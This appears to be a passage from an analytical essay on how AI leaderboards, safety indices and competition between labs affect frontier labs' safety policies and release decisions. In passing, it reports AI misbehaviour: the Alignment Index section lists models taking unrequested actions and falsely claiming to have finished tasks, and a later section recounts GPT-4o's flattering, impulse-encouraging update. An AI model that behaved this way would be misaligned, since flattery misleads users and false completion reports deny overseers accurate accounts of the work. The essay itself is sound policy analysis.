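The revenue comes from a service that Arena launched in September 2025 to test models for labs and other companies. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* explains that labs pay by the number of contests, votes and requests they use, while the voters work for free. Sacra compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the figures to broadcasters. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

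These payments show that labs value Arena's data, but not necessarily that they value rank. A lab can use votes on an unreleased model to make a better product, to climb the leaderboard, or both. The sums are also small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $100 million, Arena's annual revenue, in a little over half a day.

Arena has a conflict of interest, since it sells services to the labs it ranks and those services are worth more if labs care about their rank. Both lead investors in the October round have also backed labs on the leaderboard. Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures has invested in OpenAI. But Arena would have little to sell if people stopped trusting its rankings.

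### The press

A high rank reliably brings press coverage. Several technology sites publish weekly rankings, and labs give reporters scores to use. But the reward can be brief. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got coverage for placing second, and then that coverage turned hostile.

Nobody seems to have counted how often articles about rankings or launches also report safety results. None of the five main findings in Souissi's weekly report for early November 2026 is a safety result. They cover the race for first place, costs, the gap between Arena and Artificial Analysis, open-weight models and specialised models. The closest is a score for an OpenAI model's skill at exploiting security flaws, which the report treats as a strength. One report can't establish a pattern, but researchers could easily take a year of launch articles and record how many gave a capability score, how many gave a safety result,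 and whether the lab's own announcement had included a safety result.

Arena now offers reporters something of the kind. In October 2026 it released a leaderboard called the Alignment Index. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes three things it measures:

- whether a model takes actions that the user didn't ask for
- whether it attributes statements or facts to the wrong source
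- whether it falsely claims to have finished a task

Several OpenAI models were near the top of the early results, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. But a month later, Claude models were well ahead of OpenAI's in Arena's text ranking. If the press covers this leaderboard as eagerly as the others, labs will have a reason to compete on good behaviour, although they could try to game this ranking too.

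### Customers

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose AI models. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two had recently finished their doctorates. The table shows how many of them raised each point.

| Point | Researchers out of eight |
|---|---|
| Relied mainly on other people's recommendations | 7 |
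| Wanted leaderboards to show what models cost | 7 |
| Chose partly on cost | 5 |
| Had known little or nothing about leaderboards | 5 |
| Used leaderboards to narrow their options | 3 |

Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway. That is hard to reconcile with their own counts, in which five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards and one said they had never checked a ranking. The conclusion fits the three who used rankings to narrow their options much better than it fits the whole group.

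Rank could still matter indirectly if the colleagues who made the recommendations had looked at a leaderboard. But several of the researchers waited weeks or months before trying a model that had just reached the top. Claude Opus 5.5 held first place on Arena for four days in autumn 2026, so a customer who waits that long may never try a model while it leads. Sadeghi and colleagues say eight interviews are too few to generalise from. Their participants were also academics, who spend far less on AI than large companies do.

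Business data don't establish whether a high rank attracts customers. In July 2025, none of Anthropic's Claude models was in Arena's top five. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). By July 2026, Claude models held Arena's top four places. Anthropic's rank and customer numbers rose together over that year, which could happen if rank attracted customers or if better models improved both.

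Over the next few months, Anthropic's and OpenAI's business results don't seem to have followed Arena's text ranking. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers that slow by the company's standards and writes that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI, whose best model was only 11th on Arena in July. He suggests several causes, including users' dislike of several Claude models, problems with how Claude Fable retained customers' data, and the strength of OpenAI's new model, Astra. But Claude Opus 4.7, one of the disliked models, had been third on Arena in July, and Astra was 36th by November. One quarter is not much evidence, and a seasonal dip may have played a part.

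Large customers have little need for a leaderboard. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about 25% of its revenue between January and September 2026. Third-quarter revenue alone implies that they spent over $800 million each on average. A company spending that much can afford to test the models on its own work. Amazon's and Google's cloud services brought in 48% of revenue, though this may overlap with the 25% from the five biggest customers.

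Price differences are also much larger than most differences in rank. In Souissi's comparison, an agentic task cost $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.96 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. At 20,000 tasks a month, a business would pay about $201,000 for the first and $19,000 for the second. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the labs. Few customers are likely to keep paying ten times as much for a model that wins 53% of votes against its rival, unless that model is much better at the work they need.

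Analysts often argue that customers care more about reliability than about scores. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* makes this argument and cites its survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI for their organisations. The most common measures of success in the survey were productivity, at 55%, and lower costs, at 51%. Reliability probably affects both, since someone has to find and fix a model's mistakes, but neither figure measures it.

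In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic needs to maintain trust and accuracy to keep people using its models, and that it must quickly win business customers and become so embedded in their work that they would find it very hard to leave. This weakens the reward for rank, because customers who can't easily leave won't switch when a rival moves up two places. But it strengthens the reward for being early. In Choi and colleagues' model, a large first-mover advantage makes firms release systems before testing them properly, and the difficulty of switching is one likely source of that advantage. Labs could therefore have a strong reason to hurry even if customers never looked at a leaderboard.

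### Staff

There seems to be no public evidence that any frontier lab ties pay or promotion to benchmark scores or leaderboard ranks. No one appears to have tested whether researchers prefer to join labs with highly ranked models. OpenAI's "code red" and Meta's delayed release of Muse Spark suggest that executives worry about falling behind, but neither is evidence of how the labs pay their staff.

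The nearest evidence comes from universities. All three specialists in language processing whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best existing models. Researchers in privacy and in human–computer interaction felt no such pressure. Academic careers depend heavily on publications, so benchmark scores probably affect who gets ahead in some fields. Labs hire many people from those fields, who may bring the habit of competing on benchmarks with them. Still, the pressure to compete for rank doesn't always lead to imitation. One of the three language-processing specialists looked for new research topics where the leading models did badly.

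Many lab employees own shares in their company and would gain if a higher rank raised its value. But one researcher can do little to change the value of a large company, so this incentive is weak for most of them. Bonus plans and promotion criteria would be better evidence of whether labs reward staff for a high rank. Listed companies in the United States have to disclose how they pay their top executives, but not how they pay research staff.

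### Shareholders with few votes

Even if Anthropic's new shareholders want a high rank, they can't vote out the managers who fail to deliver it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of power:

- A single share, which the seven founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.
- A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board.
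- The ordinary shares that the public can buy carry the remaining votes, at most 49.9%.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. They would have real influence only if most of the founders couldn't agree, because the founders' votes would then split in the same proportions as the public's. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

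This arrangement removes one kind of pressure but leaves others. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the low end of the range McEachran reported before the sale, those shares would be worth around $20 billion, although each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. A lower share price would make the rest more expensive to raise. If investors came to treat rank as a sign of future profits, the founders would have reason to care about it despite their control of the votes.

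### Compared with a fund manager's risk

A fund manager's clients can do more damage by leaving than Anthropic's investors can. When clients withdraw money, the fund shrinks and its fees fall immediately. An investor who sells shares in Anthropic sells them to another investor, so the company loses no cash.

Chevalier and Ellison found that fund managers also risk losing their jobs after poor returns. No comparable estimate exists for research directors whose models drop ten places in a ranking.

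A bad result may also hurt a lab less while demand for AI is growing so fast. Poorly ranked funds lost assets in the years after 2000, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in a quarter when it was apparently losing ground to OpenAI. A lab that can grow while falling behind has less reason than a fund manager to copy others for safety. A bad result may do more harm to a smaller lab that has little revenue and depends on its next funding round, particularly if its investors have no other easy way to judge its work.

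## Safety standards set by comparison with rivals

Customers and investors compare labs with one another, and a lab can judge its own safety the same way. Many frontier labs publish a safety policy, which lists the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise to use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy. A policy can commit a lab to a fixed limit on risk, or only to being no worse than its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each combine both kinds of commitment.

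### Fixed thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in the first category if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

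OpenAI's weapons threshold compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021. Suppose a rival releases an unguarded model that teaches novices to make nerve gas. An equally dangerous OpenAI model would still fail this test, but it could pass if the baseline were today's tools, because it would add nothing new to them. Anthropic uses a similar baseline for novel weapons and gives "the best AI models as of 2023" as an example.

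These thresholds determine when a lab has to act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a similar weakness. It ties extra safeguards to defined capability levels, but the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. A lab with no numerical limit on acceptable risk may well look to what other labs do.

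### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause lets a lab change its safeguards in response to what rivals release. OpenAI announced its clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
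- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. The clause seems to have remained unchanged until at least September 2026, when OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and still linked to the April 2025 framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to extend the framework to cover training as well as release. It has since proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Such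 a rule would set an absolute standard rather than one relative to rivals, though OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

Anthropic's policy has changed much more. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. But a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

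In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made this idea, previously in a footnote, central to it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promises to delay development in some situations, which depend on its rivals. The promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

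| Rivals' position | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
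| At least one such rival has not contained the risk | No promise to delay |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The third row covers whatever the other rows don't, and the policy doesn't list it as a scenario. It is probably the most dangerous case, because several labs are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic's promises to delay also don't apply when its evidence about rivals is weak, since both require clear or strong evidence. The company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

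These provisions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold. One way to meet it is for AI to make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models, and doesn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2, released at about the same time, to have crossed the threshold. The judgement is close, since in August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures.

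Google DeepMind's exception was the loosest of the three. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) warned that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind didn't list conditions it would have to meet before using the exception. In later updates, Google DeepMind (2025) defined the capability levels more precisely, described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and added a new set of levels to track.

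### When one lab's restraint achieves little

The case for competitor clauses rests on marginal risk, the difference that one lab's model makes when others are already available:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \Pr(\text{disaster} \mid \text{both models}) - \Pr(\text{disaster} \mid \text{rival's model only})$$

Suppose ten criminal groups want help with a weapon, and each has an independent 1% chance of success if it can use a capable, unguarded model. One lab has released such a model for anyone to download. All ten groups use it, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%. If a rival then removes its own safeguards, the chance is still 9.6%, because the groups already have the help they need. Keeping the safeguards would protect nobody, and it would turn away biology students whose harmless questions trigger the rival's filters.

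This reasoning works much less well for AI that causes harm by itself. If a lab and its rival each run a system with an independent 10% chance of going disastrously wrong, the chance that at least one does is 19%, compared with 10% for the rival's system alone. The lab's system adds nine percentage points, almost as much as if it were the only one, so the rival's carelessness is hardly an excuse for running it.

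Even for misuse, the argument holds only if the rival's model is as capable as the lab's own, as easy to get, and permanently available. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded meets that description, but a model on a rival's servers might not, because the rival or a government could still withdraw it.

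Anthropic also argues more broadly that if a careful lab paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. That could be right, but it assumes that a lab has to stay at the frontier to do useful safety work. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

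Under the new policy, Anthropic must admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up that excuse as "you should see the other guy". If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

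### How small concessions add up

If labs set safety standards by comparison with rivals, each may loosen its safeguards in response to the others, much as closet indexers stay close to an index because their rivals do. OpenAI's conditions make this harder but may not prevent it.

Three hypothetical labs each receive 10,000 dangerous requests a month. Labs A and B have a clause like OpenAI's. Lab C has no such clause and advertises that its model refuses less often than theirs. At the start, A and B each let 100 of the requests through, and C lets 120 through.

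Every quarter, C relaxes its filters so that 20 more requests get through. A and B confirm that the competition has changed, announce an adjustment and let 20 more through as well. Their models now refuse almost as few requests as C's, so C relaxes its filters again to keep its selling point.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 120 | 320 |
| After one quarter | 120 | 120 | 140 | 380 |
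| After a year | 180 | 180 | 200 | 560 |
| After two years | 260 | 260 | 280 | 800 |

No single change raises the total by more than about 6%, so A and B can argue each time that they haven't meaningfully increased the overall risk. Both also remain more protective than C throughout. But after two years, two and a half times as many dangerous requests get through as at the start.

The problem is that A and B assess each adjustment separately. If they had promised never to follow a rival when doing so would raise the total more than 10% above its starting level, they would have stayed where they were. C's first change would have taken the total to 340, and a matching change by A would have taken it to 360, over the limit of 352. C might have stopped too or gone on alone, but most of the increase in the table comes from A and B, the two labs with a policy.

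OpenAI's requirement to announce adjustments helps because outsiders could count them. Staying more protective than the rival also sets a minimum standard, but the least careful lab determines how low that minimum is.

### The EU's "similarly safe" rule

Regulators use comparison too, but mostly for a different purpose. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside experts evaluate their most capable models for severe risks. They can skip this evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, judged separately for each kind of risk.

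To use the exemption, the company must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. It must also show that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability, apart from small differences that don't matter for the risk. Finally, it must show that it knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard or a new tool, that would make the new model more dangerous.

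The Code also restricts which models can serve as a reference. A newer model qualifies only if it has gone through the full assessment and its developer has concluded that the risk was acceptable and reported this to the EU's AI Office. A company must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to compare the two models. It can normally assume it knows enough about its own models but not about a rival's secret one, so companies would mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones, and a rival's reckless release would not help them qualify.

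The exemption has two weak points. First, models that were on the market before the Code can serve as references without undergoing its full assessment, provided there is no good reason to think their risk is unacceptable. Second, if each exempted model could become the reference for the next, small differences could accumulate, as they did among the three labs. Requiring a full assessment of newer references is the main protection against this accumulation.

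The Code requires a company to define in advance how much risk it will accept overall and to hold back a model that fails that test. This makes the test absolute in form, but the company chooses the level itself.

Another provision depends on other labs' practices in a more useful way. Companies that sign the Code commit to "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. On that reading, if one lab finds a better safeguard, the duty becomes stricter for every signatory.

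### Grades and ranks in the AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking of labs by safety is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. For the index published in July 2026, reviewers used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Letter grades correspond to American grade points, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. The table shows the results overall and for two of the areas.

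| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
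| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

The reviewers used a fixed scale, so the index can show how far the leader is from a good result. Anthropic came first with a C+. In existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, no company did better than a D+. Six of the nine companies failed.

The ranks are less informative. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth among its main findings. But Meta would have reached fourth place without improving at all, because its rivals got worse. Meta's D in the winter edition means it scored at least 1.0 then, and the company now in fifth place scored 0.88. Small changes in score can also look large when converted to grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but missed another C+ by only 0.02.

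A first-place ranking can even hide a decline in a company's safety standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Those companies hold the top four places in the index. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a company can be better than every alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires.

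The grades combine technical evidence with judgements of governance, transparency and written policies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not measure how safely the models behave in use.

### The race to the top

Comparison could also make labs safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a lab with good safety practices starts a "Race to the Top", in which others copy those practices to avoid looking worse. His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

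Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, since it justifies building the technology he considers dangerous, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. He also accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real". But his account is testable, because rival labs' recruiters would know whether candidates mentioned safety, and dated records could show whether a policy change followed.

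The policies themselves are better evidence, because they record some of the copying. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that two of its new kinds of report parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's policy helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. This is unusually clear evidence that a lab imitated its rivals' safety practices. Pressure from governments also played a part, since many AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies.

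Imitation can also spread weaker commitments, because a lab that wants to drop a promise will find it easier once another lab has done so. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, and Anthropic gave rivals' conduct a central place in its policy ten months later. That order doesn't prove that Anthropic copied OpenAI, since Anthropic's footnote predated OpenAI's clause and both companies faced the same competition.

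The index's recent grades give little support to the idea that rankings lead every company to improve. Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved its grade, four fell and three stayed the same. No company failed in the winter edition, but two of those eight fail now. Six months is a short time, and the reviewers may have become stricter. The companies at the bottom are a particular problem for the race to the top, because a company that already has an F and keeps its customers has little reason to fear another. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least careful lab, so a better grade for Anthropic doesn't make up for a worse one for DeepSeek.

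Labs could also game the index, because it is based partly on documents and so rewards labs for writing good ones. If the six areas count equally, DeepSeek could go from an F to a D− and overtake xAI by raising its information-sharing grade from a D− to a B. It could do most of that by publishing more documents, without making any model safer. Publication still has some value, since outsiders can't criticise safeguards they know nothing about.

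Ranking also gives the leader a reason to stop improving early. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, so it could drop a whole grade and remain first. A lab that wanted only to rank first would do better to put the effort behind that margin into something else. Grades are a better target than ranks because a lab that wanted a B would have to improve regardless of what OpenAI did.

Voluntary copying has more effect if a government later requires the practice. A law also applies to labs that don't care about their reputation for safety. GovAI notes that labs' policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But if legislators start from what labs already do, labs that weaken their policies beforehand may get a weaker law.

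### Which provisions depend on rivals

The table classifies the main provisions by whether a rival's conduct can change what a lab has to do.

| Provision | Type | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds | Absolute | None on when they apply |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | Mixed | Can lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Absolute | None; it promises to maintain or improve them |
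| Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads | Mixed | The standard is fixed, but the promise ends with the lead |
| Anthropic's promise to match safe rivals | Mixed | Applies only if those rivals have contained the risk |
| Anthropic's use of marginal risk | Relative | Can justify going ahead despite a high absolute risk |
| Google DeepMind's capability levels | Absolute | None on how it defines them |
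| Google DeepMind's 2025 condition | Relative | Could make its use of the framework depend on others |
| EU rule on "similarly safe" models | Mixed | Little, since a company mostly compares its own models |
| EU duty to be state of the art | Relative | Better practice elsewhere raises the requirement |
| AI Safety Index grades | Absolute | None in principle |
| AI Safety Index ranks | Relative | A lab can rise because others get worse |

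The thresholds that trigger extra safeguards mostly don't depend on what rivals do. Rivals matter more once a model has crossed a threshold and the lab has to decide how strong its safeguards must be and whether to stop. Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models is firmest when no rival is close or when all the close ones are careful, which is also when it has the least to lose by delaying.

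## Release decisions under competition

Safety policies leave the leading labs free to go ahead in the hardest case, when a careless rival is close behind. Their past releases give some idea of how they use that freedom. If the last step of the claim is right, some of those releases should show a lab cutting safety work to keep up with a rival.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight unnamed people who knew about the tests, that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. The sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster.

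The dates fit that explanation. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not release o3 as a separate model. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately ranked first on Arena. On 4 April, Altman announced that OpenAI would release o3 after all, and it did so on 16 April. But Altman said the reason was that GPT-5, which was meant to absorb o3, was proving harder to put together than expected.

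OpenAI found in its own tests that o3 was below its High threshold for every danger it tracked. METR said it tested an early version in a relatively short time and with only simple tools. So OpenAI cut outside testing, but no public evidence shows that longer tests would have changed its decision to release o3.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into one week. OpenAI admitted the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

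By July 2026 the problem had spread beyond one company. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers say they now get days with a new model, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out that labs give this access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester who complains about a short deadline may not get the next model.

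Rivalry is a likely cause of the shorter tests, but not the only one. More frequent releases can also shorten them. A lab that releases six models a year, each slightly better than the last, might test each for a month and do as much testing overall as a lab that spends six months on a single annual release. Whether that is less safe depends on how much each model differs from the one before. None of these reports describes a lab copying another lab's model or methods. If competition did shorten the tests, the labs were racing, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues model, where teams give up safety even if their designs have nothing in common.

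### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

A model card is a lab's description of a new model, usually including the results of its safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one, although it had promised governments that it would publish such reports. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, and OpenAI GPT-4.5 on 27 February.

Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a model card would follow. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. The card came out about three weeks after launch, and outside experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities. Google later reported that the model had crossed an internal alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, an early warning that it might be approaching one of the company's danger levels.

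Google's three-week delay in publishing its safety test results is good evidence that it prioritized the launch over documentation. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a lab can run every test and still be slow to publish the results. During those three weeks, outsiders had to rely on the company's own assurances.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on LMArena when it was released on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to The Information, a technology news site, one of his aims was for people to prefer OpenAI's models to its competitors', including in public rankings such as LMArena. This is unusually direct evidence for the second step, because Altman told his company to respond to a rival and named a leaderboard.

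There is much less evidence that safety suffered. Altman postponed work on advertising, shopping and health assistants, and a personal news digest, not safety tests. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December and published its safety results the same day. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model, which may or may not have included making it safer. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months. If so, the memo can't have started its development, though it could have changed the release date.

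Altman also aimed to reduce needless refusals, according to The Information. Refusals of harmless questions annoy users, so reducing them is an improvement. But the same adjustment can make a model comply with dangerous requests more often, so it would help to know how GPT-5.2's refusal rates changed for both harmless and dangerous requests.

OpenAI had more at stake than rank. Google said that its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, which would have given OpenAI good reason to worry even without a leaderboard.

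### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users' ideas, including bad ones, and encourage their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. People often cite this as a case of a lab chasing approval at the expense of safety, and OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, partly supports that view.

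OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its answers. This and other changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

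This was a failure of safety work, because the testers noticed something and the company released the model anyway. El and Zou's experiments would also lead us to expect this kind of harm from training on approval. But the approval came from OpenAI's own users, not from Arena's voters, and OpenAI's account mentions neither a rival nor a ranking. A company with no competitors might have done the same. The case supports the view that optimising for approval is risky, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of relative rank.

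### Anthropic's delay

The clearest case against the claim came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The delay, which no incident had prompted, runs from November to January, for at least six weeks, and is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement.

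Anthropic had also held back finished models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while improving its monitoring.

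Anthropic waited even though OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month and Anthropic was already behind Google and Meta on Arena's text leaderboard. A lab that cared most about rank would have released what it had.

It is harder to say how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would halve that lead. But its researchers will keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November.

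For the same reason, the delay may do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including the effect of a waiting period between training a model and using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

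| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
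| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. All the figures depend on a model of a process that hasn't happened yet, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Their ordering makes sense, though. Postponing a training run causes one delay, and research continues in the meantime. A waiting period delays every new model, so each one starts speeding up work on the next a little later.

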